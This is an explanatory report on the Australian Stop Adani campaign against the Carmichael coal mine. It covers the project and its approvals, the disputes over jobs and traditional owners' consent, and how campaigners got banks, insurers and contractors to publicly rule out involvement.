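# The Stop Adani campaign against the lenders, insurers and contractors of the Carmichael coal mine

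## The coal project, its owner and the campaign

Stop Adani is an Australian environmental campaign against the Carmichael coal mine in central Queensland, which is owned by the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate. The mine produces thermal coal, which power stations burn to generate electricity. It was the first large mine in the Galilee Basin, an inland region where coal had not been mined before.

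From the mid-2010s the campaigners directed much of their effort at the project's partner companies, the lenders, insurers, brokers, contractors and suppliers that a project needs but that don't own it. They asked each for a rule-out statement, a public or written commitment not to work on, fund or insure the project. In *Stop Adani*, Market Forces counts over 100 major companies that have publicly ruled themselves out. Adani still shipped its first coal at the end of 2021, and the mine produced nearly 13 million tonnes in 2024, according to Environmental Law Australia, an online collection of environmental law case studies. The collection also describes the campaign as the biggest of its kind in Australia since the fight over the Franklin River in the 1980s.

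### The mine, the railway and the port

Adani applied to the Queensland government in October 2010. At full size the mine would have produced 60 million tonnes of coal per year (60 Mtpa) from open pits and underground workings, making it the largest coal mine in Australia. During the approval process, Adani reduced the mine's planned life from 150 years in 2010 to 90 in 2012 and, by 2015, to 60 years with a total output of 2.3 billion tonnes. The yearly target stayed the same until 2018, when the company announced a much smaller first stage.

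Accounts that pair a 388 km railway with a cost of about A$16 billion combine two versions of the plan. *Carmichael Coal Mine and Rail Project*, the Queensland Coordinator-General's official record of the assessment, gives an investment of A$16.5 billion for the mine and a 189 km line. The Coordinator-General, who assesses large developments for the state, dealt separately with a second line in *North Galilee Basin Rail project* (2014). This was 311.6 km of standard-gauge track to the coast, with an estimated cost of A$2.2 billion and room for 100 million tonnes a year. Adani later advertised a single 388 km railway from the mine to the port. In September 2018 it replaced these plans with about 200 km of narrow-gauge track that would feed into the existing network (Adani 2018).

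Adani already held a coal terminal on the coast at Abbot Point, which the Queensland government leased to it in May 2011 for 99 years. The terminal began loading ships in 1984 and is now called the North Queensland Export Terminal (NQXT). Adani proposed to build a second terminal beside it with a capacity of 70 Mtpa, according to *Remote Prospects*, a financial study that judged the whole scheme uncommercial for investors.

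In a brochure published after June 2017, the Adani group listed ten ports in operation or under construction, 5,000 km of power transmission infrastructure, coal and solar power stations and India's largest edible-oil business. Under what it called its "pit to plug" plan for Carmichael, it would dig the coal, load it at its own terminal and burn it in its own Indian power stations. Because this plan required no outside buyer or port, campaigners had fewer companies to approach than with an ordinary exporter. In November 2020 the group renamed its Australian subsidiary from Adani Mining to Bravus Mining and Resources.

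### What a large mine buys from outsiders

The Adani group has its own ports and power stations, but it still needed many outside companies to open a mine of this size. The 2017 brochure describes several of their contracts. The engineering firm AECOM was to survey and design the railway, and the mining contractor Downer was to build and run the mine. Arrium had an A$74 million order for more than 54,000 tonnes of railway steel, and Austrak had an A$82 million order for 730,000 concrete sleepers.

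Miners commonly hire a rail company to haul their coal under a take-or-pay contract, in which they pay for an agreed tonnage whether or not they send it. Adani instead set up its own haulage firm, Bowen Rail, in 2020. As Argus Media explained in *Adani pushes ahead with Australian coal mine*, this avoided take-or-pay terms but raised the capital the project needed at the start.

Unlike most of these purchases, insurance expires. A major project has several types of cover, and Market Forces notes that the owner usually has to renew them every 12 to 24 months. An insurer that agreed to cover the project one year must therefore soon decide again, and will face the same protesters when it does.

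Finance is normally a mine's largest purchase. In project finance, lenders fund a single project and can be repaid only from that project's income. If Carmichael had been financed this way and failed, its lenders would have had no claim on Adani's ports or power stations. They would therefore have studied the coal price, the permits and the sales contracts closely before signing, and they would have been publicly linked to the mine.

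Group-level finance is money that a parent or sister company raises on the strength of its own business and can then pass to the project, even if the lender never agreed to fund a coal mine. *Carmichael coal mine project*, by BankTrack, a group that monitors what banks fund, gives an example. Deutsche Bank, Standard Chartered, Barclays and JPMorgan Chase had all refused to arrange finance for Carmichael, yet in 2020 Adani's ports company appointed all four to run a US$1.25 billion bond issue. BankTrack pointed out that Adani might be able to move the proceeds to Australia, but this does not establish that it did.

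A third term, self-funding, means that the owner pays from its own resources without outside project finance. The Adani group announced in November 2018 that it would pay for the whole mine and railway this way (Adani, 2018). Self-funding is hard to distinguish from group-level finance, since a group's "own resources" may include money it has borrowed elsewhere. Outsiders also cannot easily check where the money comes from. Environmental Law Australia quotes van der Laan, a University of Sydney accounting professor, who thought the group's web of companies and trusts looked designed to obscure transfers and loans between them.

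### The objections

Campaigners objected first of all to the emissions. The figure they relied on came from a joint report that an expert witness for Adani and one for the objectors wrote in 2015 for the Land Court of Queensland, which hears objections to mining leases. *Australian Conservation Foundation Incorporated v Minister for the Environment* (2016), a Federal Court of Australia judgment, later summarised the report. Burning the mine's coal would release about 4.64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, some 54 times as much as the mining itself. The two experts estimated that the world could emit 850 billion tonnes after 2015 if warming was to stay below 2°C, and the mine's coal would use up 1/183 of that allowance.

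That estimate is for the full project of 2.3 billion tonnes. At the 2024 rate of output, Adani would need more than 170 years to mine that much coal, but the federal approval expires in 2090. Campaigners at Market Forces also warned that the mine would help open the Galilee Basin to further mines. Adani agreed on this point and promoted its railway as open-access infrastructure with spare capacity for later projects.

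The Great Barrier Reef became part of the argument because of both the port and global warming. The original port expansion involved dredging and dumping spoil inside the marine park, a proposal that Adani later abandoned. On warming, the coral scientist Ove Hoegh-Guldberg told the Land Court that at 3°C above pre-industrial temperatures, anything resembling the present reef would vanish.

The concern inland was water, because the Doongmabulla Springs, a group of wetlands outside the mining lease, depend on groundwater that the mine was likely to draw down. According to a 2021 Flinders University paper cited by BankTrack, scientists still did not understand the springs' water sources well enough, which left the wetland at risk of irreversible decline. The site was also habitat for the black-throated finch, an endangered bird whose presence caused Adani considerable trouble in the approval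 process.

### The dispute over traditional owners' consent

The mine lies on the land of the Wangan and Jagalingou people, who registered a native title claim over roughly 30,000 square kilometres in 2004. Registration gave them a right to negotiate over mining leases but no veto. When the claim group rejected a land use agreement, Adani went to the National Native Title Tribunal, which ruled on 8 April 2015 that the mine could proceed. Adrian Burragubba, an elder who opposed the mine, challenged that ruling, and the Federal Court of Australia (2016) dismissed his case.

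Adani kept negotiating, and on 16 April 2016 a meeting in Maryborough voted 294 to 1 for an agreement. The company has quoted that result ever since. Seven of the twelve people who formally represented the claim signed the agreement. Opponents called the event a "sham meeting" that Adani had funded, NDTV reported in *Australia Mining Project Gets Traditional Owner's Nod*.

The five argued in court, among other things, that the organisers had let people vote without properly checking who they were. Justice Reeves of the Federal Court of Australia rejected the challenge in *Kemppi v Adani Mining Pty Ltd (No 4)* (2018). The law required reasonable efforts to find everyone who "may hold" native title in the area, and he read this as calling for a broad search. He held that it did not matter if some voters were not in fact Wangan and Jagalingou. Three judges dismissed an appeal in *Kemppi v Adani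 Mining Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2019).

The judgments establish that the agreement was validly registered. They establish much less about whether the Wangan and Jagalingou consented as a people, because the court's test did not require it to determine which voters belonged to that people. Market Forces still maintains that the traditional owners never gave free, prior and informed consent. In August 2019 it emerged that Queensland had granted Adani freehold title over land at the site, which BankTrack said effectively made protesters trespassers on their own country.

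### The owner's case, and the 10,000 jobs

Adani said the mine would bring Queensland around A$22 billion in mining taxes and royalties, and that its coal would help bring electricity to 100 million people in India, through modern power stations that burn less coal per unit of power. The state government was enthusiastic. In the Queensland Government's *Coordinator-General decides on Galilee Mine* (2014), deputy premier Jeff Seeney spoke of up to 2,500 construction jobs, 3,900 operating jobs and A$3 billion a year for the state's economy at full export capacity.

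The figure most people heard, though, was 10,000 jobs. Adani used it in television advertisements, according to *Expert evidence given to case against Adani coal mine at Carmichael* by The Australia Institute, a think tank whose director testified for the objectors. But Adani's economist, Jerome Fahrer of the consultancy ACIL Allen, told the Land Court under oath that the mine and railway would add an average of 1,464 full-time-equivalent jobs a year in Australia, 1,206 of them in Queensland.

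Adani replied that its larger figure also covered the port and the 310 km railway, Mining Monthly reported. This can account for only part of the gap, because the Coordinator-General had expected the railway to support 369 jobs once it was running. The method of counting probably matters more. The objectors' lawyer, Jo-Anne Bragg, explained in New Matilda's *Big Coal's 10,000 Jobs Claim Has Been Inflated Almost 10-Fold, Court Hears* (2015) that Fahrer's net figure included indirect jobs but subtracted those that other industries would lose to the mine. A worker who leaves a farm or another mine for Carmichael does not add a job to the economy.

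The Land Court's president, Carmel MacDonald, accepted Fahrer's figure. She also found that Adani had probably overstated the price of its coal, and with it the royalties and company tax, as Farmonline reported in *Adani overstated mine benefits*. But she recommended approval, and she did not accept the objectors' evidence that the mine would be financially unviable. In August 2017 Adani was still promising 10,000 direct and indirect jobs, in a statement that Mining Weekly carried in *Activist loses court challenge against Carmichael coal mine*.

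### Who campaigned, and why they turned to companies

Several groups ran the campaign. Market Forces, an Australian group that presses financial companies to stop backing fossil fuels, tracked which firms had links to the project and which had refused to be involved. The international climate network 350.org brought experience from similar campaigns abroad. The Stop Adani alliance joined national and local groups under one name, and Galilee Blockade specialised in disruptive protest. Wangan and Jagalingou people who opposed the mine fought it in court and appealed directly to banks and investors. Most of the environmental lawsuits came from older conservation groups, including the Australian Conservation Foundation and the Mackay Conservation Group, and from a Queensland group, Coast and Country.

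The lawsuits had one early success. On 4 August 2015 the Federal Court set aside the mine's federal approval, with all parties' agreement, because the environment minister had not considered official conservation advice on two threatened reptiles, the yakka skink and the ornamental snake. The minister read the advice and approved the mine again ten weeks later.

This was typical of what the courts could offer. When Justice Griffiths dismissed the Australian Conservation Foundation's case in 2016, he stressed that a judicial review examines only whether the minister's decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. An unlawful decision goes back to the minister, who may correct the legal error and make the same decision again. The Land Court could hear evidence on the merits, but it only makes a recommendation to the government. It also held that it could not weigh the emissions from burning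 the coal when considering the mining lease, according to a case summary from InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Opponents' court victories in 2019 and 2021 concerned the mine's water supply schemes and left its main approval in place.

The project still needed finance, which opponents had identified early on as its weak point. In May 2014, on the day Queensland announced its approval, the analyst Tim Buckley of IEEFA, an energy-finance institute critical of coal, declared in *$16 Billion Carmichael Mine "Fundamentally Unprofitable, Unviable" Says Finance Analyst* (2014) that the project was impossible to finance. Buckley noted that the thermal coal price had halved in three years. A year later one of Adani's own expert witnesses, Jon Stanford, agreed in the Land Court that the mine was "an extremely risky project" financially. Banks thus had commercial as well as reputational reasons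 to stay away, which makes it harder to credit the campaign with their refusals.

Campaigners put pressure on companies while the court cases were under way. French banks ruled out funding in April 2015, while the Land Court was still hearing witnesses. The news that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had given up its role as Adani's financial adviser broke on 5 August 2015, the day after the Federal Court's order. The two kinds of pressure may well have reinforced each other, since each month in court gave lenders more time to reconsider. Michael Roche of the Queensland Resources Council, a mining industry group, told International Coal News that the lawsuits followed a published activist plan to "disrupt and delay" coal exports. By 2017 the main challenges to the approvals had failed, and the companies that Adani still needed had become the more promising target.

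The dates below come mainly from the Queensland Coordinator-General, Environmental Law Australia and BankTrack.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2010 | Adani applies to Queensland for the mine and railway |
| May 2011 | Adani leases the Abbot Point coal terminal for 99 years |
| May 2014 | The Queensland Coordinator-General recommends approval |
| July 2014 | The federal environment minister approves the mine |
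| April 2015 | French banks rule out funding it |
| August 2015 | The Federal Court sets the approval aside; Commonwealth Bank and Standard Chartered leave the project |
| October 2015 | The minister approves the mine a second time |
| December 2015 | The Land Court recommends the mining lease |
| April 2016 | Queensland grants the lease; the Maryborough meeting votes for the land use agreement |
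| June 2017 | Adani announces its final investment decision |
| September 2018 | Adani adopts the shorter railway |
| November 2018 | Adani announces that the group will fund the mine itself |
| June 2019 | Queensland gives the last environmental approval and construction begins |
| June 2021 | Miners reach the first coal |
| December 2021 | The first shipment leaves for export |

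## How campaigners got companies to refuse the project

Campaigners used much the same routine on banks, insurers and contractors. They worked out which companies Adani might need, asked each for a statement ruling out involvement in the project, published the answer, and put more pressure on any company that refused or stayed silent. They cited each company that ruled the project out when they approached the next one. Market Forces' web page *The Adani List* records most of the results, separating companies that have ruled out the project from those that have worked on it or have not ruled it out.

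### From a tip-off to a public refusal

Insurance policies and tenders are usually confidential, so the companies were hard to identify. Employees supplied several of the names. Claims Journal (2020) reported that in June 2020 the Sydney Morning Herald identified four insurers from invoices leaked by an employee of the broker Marsh & McLennan. Market Forces published a tip-off about another broker, Lockton, on 23 June 2022. By 26 August Lockton had replied that it never signed the letter of appointment it had received and would not broker insurance for the mine.

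When campaigners had no leaked information, they made educated guesses about which companies might be involved. Organisers at 350.org Australia reasoned that a project this large would need one of the country's four big banks, as they recalled in Commons Social Change Library's *How to Win by Thinking like Your Opponent*. In *Phone ARK to Stop Adani* (2021), the British group Coal Action Network asked volunteers to call Ark, an underwriter in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, and tell staff that the company might be insuring the mine, since it had not joined the Lloyd's insurers that had refused. This gave even companies with no connection to Adani a reason to respond.

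The guide also included the statement campaigners wanted from Ark: "Ark will not provide insurance for Adani's Carmichael coal mine, rail, or port." If Ark already insured the project, campaigners would treat this as a promise not to renew, so the company could agree without breaking a contract. Volunteers who were told only that Ark wasn't involved were to ask for that in writing.

Companies that resisted the campaign faced protests. 350.org Australia targeted the Commonwealth Bank because it was the largest of Australia's four major banks and the organisers thought it was the most likely to lend to the project. Westpac had a greener reputation and looked easier to persuade, but losing it would have worried Adani less. In one week of action and the days around it, local groups held 115 protests at more than 50 Commonwealth Bank branches, including a day-long sit-in in Melbourne.

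A week before a second round of protests, the bank privately told the coalition that it had decided against funding Adani and wanted the protests to stop. The organisers replied that they would go ahead unless the bank made a public statement. By their account, the bank tipped off a reporter within 24 hours. The organisers wanted a public statement because a private assurance would not have influenced the other banks.

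The Australian Youth Climate Coalition also used banks against each other. When Westpac would not change its position, the group turned to the bank's three large rivals, then stepped up its Westpac campaign again as Adani was arranging finance. The Energy Mix reported in May 2017, after Westpac introduced a policy that excluded the mine, that volunteers had "adopted" 150 branches and visited them every week.

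The same tactic failed with Hamilton, another insurer. Coal Action Network's *Hamilton Power Hours* suggested that callers tell Hamilton's staff that 36 insurers had ruled out the mine and that the insurance press had named the company as one of the few still avoiding a commitment. Hamilton threatened legal action, which the group took as proof that the calls were working. But the environmental principles Hamilton published in late 2021 did not restrict coal insurance, and Market Forces still lists it among the companies that have not ruled out the project.

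The number of insurers refusing the project grew quickly. Campaigners counted 14 in August 2019, and Insurance Post's *Convex publicly rules out insuring Adani and further thermal coal production* described Convex as the 43rd in February 2022. Insurers were also withdrawing from coal in general during these years, so one refusal leading to another can't account for all of the increase.

### What the 113 companies promised

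The Adani List names 113 companies that have ruled the project out, of which 55 are in finance, 45 in insurance, and 13 in engineering, transport and other services. Another 77 companies have worked on the project, financed it or not ruled it out, though in some cases Market Forces only believes they are involved. Of these, 43 are in construction and related services, 18 in insurance and 16 in finance. Campaigners evidently found it much easier to get refusals from financial companies than from builders.

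The 113 statements differ a good deal in what they promise. Sorted by their wording, they fall into four groups.

| What the entry contains | Finance | Insurance | Engineering and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal that names the project or Adani | 31 | 28 | 11 | 70 |
| A general policy that would exclude the mine | 18 | 14 | 0 | 32 |
| No involvement, or an ended role, with no promise | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
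| A refusal reported only by others | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **55** | **45** | **13** | **113** |

A few entries could go in a different row. Hiscox, for instance, cited its coal policy and had no interest in "coal mines like Adani's". That response is close to a named refusal, but it is listed here as a general policy.

In 34 of the 70 named refusals, the company describes only its present plans or intentions, which could change. Travelers "has no plans to insure" the mine, and the National Australia Bank has "no plans to be involved" in financing it. Seven of the 70 concern only the coal port or its bonds. About 20 companies, including the insurer Arch and the engineering firm Cardno, state flatly that they will not take part in the project or work for Adani again. Judging the refusals by their wording is a harsh test, because company lawyers generally prefer "no intention" to "never",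 and a company that publishes either will find it awkward to sign up later.

A general coal policy can be more valuable to campaigners than a named refusal because it covers other mines too. Westpac's policy limited lending for new thermal coal mines to existing coal regions, which excluded the whole Galilee Basin without mentioning it. But such policies also leave room for interpretation. Standard Chartered ruled out project finance for new coal mines that are "standalone, non captive". A captive mine supplies its owner's own plants, which is arguably what Adani planned for Carmichael. (The bank had separately ended its role in the project.)

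Insurers do not fully carry out these policies either. *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2025) used insurance certificates of US coal mines, obtained through freedom-of-information requests, and found that insurers with a coal policy reduced the number of mines they covered by 16% and the tonnage by 66%, relative to other insurers. Many of the policies were vague or contained exemptions, such as for existing mines. A general policy is therefore decent evidence that an insurer would have turned Carmichael down, but weaker evidence than a refusal of the mine itself.

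Market Forces is inconsistent about companies that merely deny being involved. Korea's National Pension Service answered "none" when asked about any investment in the project, and the insurer Canopius said it was not in negotiations to cover the mine. Market Forces counts both answers as refusals. It does not count similar answers from Sompo, Starr and Aon, noting beside each that the statement leaves future involvement open. The Commonwealth Bank's entry is odder still, because the bank said only that it was not among those that "have been, or will be, asked" to consider the financing.

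It is also unclear how many of the 113 companies Adani ever approached. Only 26 entries contain evidence that the company had worked on the project, held or handled Adani debt, or at least considered taking part. The true number must be higher, since the Commonwealth Bank had been Adani's financial adviser and its entry doesn't mention this. Perpetual, a trustee company, said it would decline if Adani approached it.

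The list can thus fairly be described as "over 100 companies", but about 70 companies refused the project by name and about 20 did so without qualification. Campaigners had used the looser way of counting since the early years of the campaign. Around the time of Adani's investment decision in 2017, Julien Vincent, the head of Market Forces, said 23 banks had "either distanced themselves" from Galilee Basin projects or adopted policies against financing the mine, according to Caruana in *Hogsback and the reverse logic of Adani protestors*.

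The list also omits Lockton's written refusal of August 2022. Market Forces still names Probitas, a Lloyd's insurer, as a likely participant, although the Commons Social Change Library reports that Probitas announced it had stopped participating.

Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company has kept its word. By August 2019 campaigners counted Liberty Mutual among the insurers that had refused the project. The invoices leaked in 2020 indicated that a Liberty subsidiary had charged Adani for policies covering work at Carmichael since November 2019. According to Claims Journal, Liberty replied that it had no active policies for the mine and had ruled out insuring it in future.

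### The cost of resisting and the cost of conceding

Corporate campaigners often assume that a company will yield when it expects to lose more by resisting the campaign than by conceding. A company that resists can lose customers, staff and management time, while one that concedes mainly loses the profit on the work it gives up.

Joseph Luders, a scholar of the US civil rights movement, developed a theory of how targets respond to protest. *Vacillators or Resisters?*, by Turner and De Fazio, applies it to Northern Ireland. Luders predicts that a target will give way if protest does it serious harm and meeting the demand would do it little. It will resist if protest does it little harm and meeting the demand would do a lot. If both would do serious harm, it will waver between token concessions, negotiation and repression. If both would do little, it will follow local custom.

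A hypothetical example shows why campaigners try to reach a company before it signs. Suppose a mine owner offers a contractor a A$20 million contract with a 10% margin, or A$2 million in profit. The contractor expects protests to cost it A$500,000 in security and staff time. It also sees a 10% chance of losing other clients worth A$20 million in profit, an expected loss of A$2 million. These expected costs exceed the profit by A$500,000, so the contractor has a financial reason to refuse. After signing, leaving would cost it A$4 million, made up of a A$3 million penalty and A$1 million of equipment it couldn't use elsewhere, so staying would be the smaller loss.

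| Invented figures, A$ million | Before signing | After signing |
|---|---|---|
| Profit given up | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Equipment with no other use | 0 | 1.0 |
| Penalty for leaving | 0 | 3.0 |
| **Total cost of conceding** | **2.0** | **6.0** |
| **Expected cost of resisting** | **2.5** | **2.5** |
| Decision | Refuse the work | Stay |

Protests that stop a company from signing a contract fail once it has signed, when they would have to cost the company more than twice as much to make it leave. An insurer is back in the position of a company that has not signed each time a policy comes up for renewal. A company that Adani was never going to approach gives up nothing by refusing, which probably explains why many of the statements on the list were easy to get. Those statements cost Adani little directly, but they made the companies that had not refused more conspicuous.

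To concede, Adani would have had to give up the mine and whatever it had already spent on it. Australian consumers had no product to boycott, because Adani meant to burn the coal itself. Large insurers, by contrast, often get under 2% of their premiums from fossil fuel projects, according to a report by the research group Social Change Lab, as summarised by the Commons Social Change Library. Most of their customers are buying car, home or health insurance and can go elsewhere. Consistent with this, Carradori and colleagues found that specialty insurers and those not listed on a stock exchange, which plausibly face less pressure from the public and investors, were less likely to adopt restrictive coal policies.

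One weakness of the comparison is that companies rarely disclose either cost, so almost any decision can be made to fit it afterwards. Turner and De Fazio also object that Luders leaves out ideology and emotion. They give the example of William Craig, a Northern Ireland minister who kept opposing the civil rights movement even though he lost his post for it. Convictions can matter in companies too, in either direction. Cardno, for example, mentioned that Adani had been controversial among Cardno's staff.

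Conceding can also harm a company beyond the loss of one contract. Directors may worry that giving in publicly will invite another campaign, which would explain why the Commonwealth Bank first tried a private assurance. Politicians can punish a company for refusing. *Review of Insurance Carriers Operating in Alaska* (2025), a December letter to AIG on behalf of the state of Alaska, argued that state law requires insurers to base their decisions on risk and not on environmental commitments. The comparison favours campaigners most when the harm from conceding has a clear upper limit, which may not be true of AI labs that fear falling behind their rivals.

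### AIG and the All Blacks

AIG, a large American insurer, was one of the companies that never gave campaigners a statement ruling out the mine. In late August 2019, more than 100,000 people called on it to do so, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AIG urged to stop insuring Australian coal mine by 100,000 environmental protestors* (2019). Days later, an AIG employee told the campaign that the company was already insuring preliminary works at the site under policies that would expire on 30 September. AIG refused to comment.

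Campaigners then turned to AIG's best-known sponsorship. Its logo had been on the jerseys of the All Blacks, New Zealand's national rugby team, since 2012, under a deal reportedly worth about $80 million (RNZ, *New Zealand Rugby loses major sponsor*, 2020). Shortly before the Rugby World Cup, 350 Aotearoa, the New Zealand branch of 350.org, and the petition group SumOfUs asked New Zealand Rugby to drop AIG until AIG dropped Adani.

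Supporters posted on social media during every All Blacks match and delivered a "red card" to AIG's Auckland office. Hundreds rang the company's New Zealand offices. Scoop's *NZ Rugby receives call to drop AIG sponsorship over coal* (2019) reports that campaigners met New Zealand Rugby on 9 October and handed over a petition with 35,000 signatures.

Neither organisation gave in publicly. Market Forces complained in *AIG hangs sponsorship partner NZ Rugby out to dry* (2019) that, by 21 October, New Zealand Rugby had refused to review the sponsorship and AIG still had not clarified its position. For New Zealand Rugby, conceding would have meant losing its main sponsor over a mine in another country. The campaign could do it much less harm than AIG in other ways, so a comparison of its likely losses from conceding and from refusing would predict its refusal.

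350 Aotearoa declared victory anyway. Its organisers wrote that a corporate campaign has won when "the culprit has to go looking elsewhere", and they had heard that Adani was now approaching Lloyd's of London. By this standard, a campaign succeeds once the owner has to seek another insurer, even if the first one announces nothing and the owner finds a replacement. Adani did find one, according to Market Forces, which says that Lloyd's insurers have been involved in covering the project since 2019.

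The timing makes it hard to credit the rugby campaign with AIG's departure. Market Forces first published the leak on 16 September, in *Tip-off reveals AIG is Adani's insurer* (2019). By then, the employee had already reported that head office had told the Australian branch not to renew, and the New Zealand groups were only starting their campaign. They may still have helped, because the employee said that the Australian office wanted to keep Adani as a customer, and publicity would have made it harder for that office to go against head office in New York. The petition in August could also have influenced head office, but nothing on the public record confirms this.

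In January 2020 AIG gave notice that it would end its sponsorship of the All Blacks in 2021. It gave no reason, but *All Blacks and chief sponsor to part ways*, an AFP report carried by Jacaranda FM, linked the decision to the team's disappointing World Cup.

It is unclear why AIG put up with weeks of bad publicity when a one-sentence statement might have ended it. Confidentiality may be part of the reason, since the broker Willis Towers Watson told Market Forces that it never comments on its clients. AIG also had a large coal business to protect. It was still the biggest insurer of US coal by production capacity a year after it announced a general coal policy in March 2022, according to Net Zero Investor's *Insurers continue to underwrite coal despite net zero pledges*. Publicly refusing Carmichael might have drawn attention to the US mines it insured. Market Forces asked whether the 2022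 policy ruled out Carmichael and got no reply. In August 2022 a new tip-off linked AIG to insurance for the mine's railway, and the company again declined to clarify its role.

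## Banks and public lenders

The original Carmichael project was too large for a handful of banks to finance. The twenty biggest lenders to coal mining in Australia, listed in Market Forces' *French banks rule out funding Galilee coal exports!* (2015), lent about A$11.6 billion to the whole industry between 2008 and 2014, whereas Adani's mine and railway were to cost A$16.5 billion. Australia's four largest banks put an average of A$65 million into each coal mining deal, but they could lend much more to a client they wanted. In November 2013 Commonwealth Bank, Westpac and Deutsche Bank together lent Adani $1.2 billion for its coal port, according to Market Forces' *Deutsche Bank rules out financing Abbot Point coal port expansion* (2014). At that average of $400 million each, Adani would have needed 25 banks to borrow A$10 billion.

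Banks usually share a loan of this kind through a syndicate. One or two lead banks examine the project, agree terms with the borrower and invite other banks to take a share. Each bank that refuses leaves the others with a larger share of a loan that only the mine's income can repay. A bank that Adani approached late would also wonder what the earlier banks had found in the accounts. Market Forces stressed reputation, arguing that banks would hesitate to fund a project that so many other banks had publicly turned down.

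### International banks, 2014 to 2015

The first refusals concerned the port. In May 2014 Tony Brown, who ran tour boats on the Great Barrier Reef, bought shares in Deutsche Bank so that he could speak at its annual meeting in Frankfurt. More than 180,000 Germans had signed a petition against the port's expansion. An interpreter was still reading out Brown's speech when Jürgen Fitschen, one of the bank's two chief executives, announced that the bank would not consider financing the expansion (Muller 2014, *Bid to save the reef*). Fitschen's reason was that UNESCO and the Australian government disagreed about how the expansion would affect the reef, so the objection would have lapsed if they had come to agree. His statement did not cover the mine.

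HSBC, Royal Bank of Scotland and Barclays refused to fund the port expansion in the same year. In October 2014 the American campaign group Rainforest Action Network published written commitments from Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase in *Abbot Point coal export project presents dire threat to climate* (2014). Citigroup and JPMorgan said they would not fund any resources project inside a world heritage area, and Goldman Sachs cited damage to critical natural habitat, according to the TJRyan Foundation's *US banks vow not to fund Great Barrier Reef coal ports*. These general rules applied to the port but not to the mine, which was 300 km inland.

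Three French banks went further on 8 April 2015, when BNP Paribas, Société Générale and Crédit Agricole ruled out the proposed Galilee Basin mines as well as the port, after Friends of the Earth France wrote to them. AFP's *India's Adani dismisses banks' Australia coal project snub* (2015) reported an Adani spokesman's reply that the company had never formally asked them for money, so their decision had "no bearing" on it. That may well have been true at the time, but the three banks had taken part in 36 loans to Australian coal mining since 2008, and a company trying to assemble a very large syndicate would probably have approached at least one of them eventually.

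Standard Chartered had more to give up because it was already working for Adani on the mine. In early August 2015, Greenpeace activists put stickers on cash machines at more than 100 of the bank's branches in Hong Kong, and the head of Greenpeace UK wrote to its directors. On 10 August, the bank announced that it and Adani had agreed to end its role. According to *StanChart backs off Australian coal mining project* (Slater, 2015), the bank attributed this to its own continuing review and the delays to Adani's approvals.

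### Australia's four largest banks

Published accounts give different dates for the big Australian banks' refusals, mostly because they count different events. Eco-Business' *Financial blow for Adani as Westpac rules out funding Carmichael mine* reports that Commonwealth Bank, National Australia Bank (NAB) and ANZ ruled out finance in 2015 or 2016, and that Westpac was the last of the four to do so, in April 2017. Commonwealth Bank had by then stopped advising Adani, but it did not make its public statement about lending until August 2017.

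| Bank | Date | What the bank announced |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | 5 August 2015 | The end of its role as Adani's financial adviser |
| NAB | 3 September 2015 | No involvement in financing the mine and no plans for any |
| ANZ | 16 December 2016 | Shrinking loans to coal mining, a trend its chief executive did not expect to reverse |
| Westpac | 28 April 2017 | A lending policy whose conditions the mine could not meet |
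| Commonwealth Bank | August 2017 | That it was not among the banks Adani had asked, or would ask, to lend |

ANZ's date is the weakest of these because its chief executive, Shayne Elliott, was talking about the bank's coal lending in general. He was speaking to reporters after an annual meeting at which shareholders had criticised it, and Market Forces (2016) took his remark as "effectively ruling out" Carmichael. NAB did name the mine, in a statement that Market Forces said its staff gave at a meeting with Adrian Burragubba, the Wangan and Jagalingou elder who had challenged the mine in court. But NAB added that it judged projects case by case, and it did not rule out other coal projects. Adani again replied that it had not sought the money, according to SBS News' *NAB wasn't asked for mine funding*.

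### Why Commonwealth Bank left

Commonwealth Bank was the most serious loss for Adani, because it was advising the company on how to finance the mine as well as lending to the port. Julien Vincent of Market Forces argued in Reuters' *Bank ends adviser role in blow for Adani's Australian coal mine* (2015) that an adviser was in line to become a leading lender, and that Adani had lost hundreds of millions of dollars in possible loans and the credibility of having a big local bank involved. Other banks also had reason to take notice, since Commonwealth Bank had access to the project's finances.

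The parties gave different reasons for the split. Campaigners credited "months of sustained community pressure" in Market Forces' *Commonwealth pulls out of Carmichael mega-mine* (2015). Michael West Media's *Adani and Commonwealth Bank part ways* (2015) reports three other accounts. The bank said only that the contract had ended because Adani was concentrating on its outstanding approvals. Unnamed sources told the newspaper group Fairfax that the bank had worried about both the environmental controversy and the financial risk as coal prices fell. Adani insisted it had ended the contract itself because the approvals were taking so long, and said it would happily work with the bank again.

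Adani's version is plausible. The company had already suspended its project manager, four engineering firms and its construction partner, the Korean steelmaker Posco, and a week earlier Fairfax had reported that Adani was dismissing most of the staff at its Brisbane headquarters. It would probably have had little immediate use for a financial adviser. But Adani also had an obvious interest in not looking abandoned, and even if its explanation is true, the bank may have been glad to go.

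Ending the advisory contract did not settle whether Commonwealth Bank would lend, so campaigners kept pressing it. 350.org describes a private assurance that soon reached a reporter, which probably dates from this later stage because it concerned funding. The August 2017 statement appeared in the Australian Financial Review, and BankTrack's *Commonwealth Bank indicates it will not lend to Adani's Carmichael coalmine* (2017) credits "extensive pressure" from Market Forces and its allies. But the statement's wording implies that Adani would never ask the bank for a loan, which the bank could hardly know unless the two had discussed it. This suggests that the bank had already decided privately, and that the protests forced it to say so.

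### How Westpac's policy excluded the mine

In December 2015, as governments were concluding the Paris climate agreement, Westpac's chief executive, Brian Hartzer, committed the bank at its annual meeting to the goal of limiting warming to 2°C. Campaigners built on this commitment, arguing that a bank with this goal could not finance any expansion of fossil fuels. Westpac then spent about 18 months on research and drafting, according to Market Forces' *Westpac's new climate change policy* (2017).

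Protesters kept pressing Westpac while it worked on the policy. Eco-Business reported that they visited branches, projected messages onto the bank's buildings and pasted anti-coal slogans over the screens of its cash machines. In April 2017 they turned up at its 200th birthday celebrations. Westpac released its new climate plan later that month.

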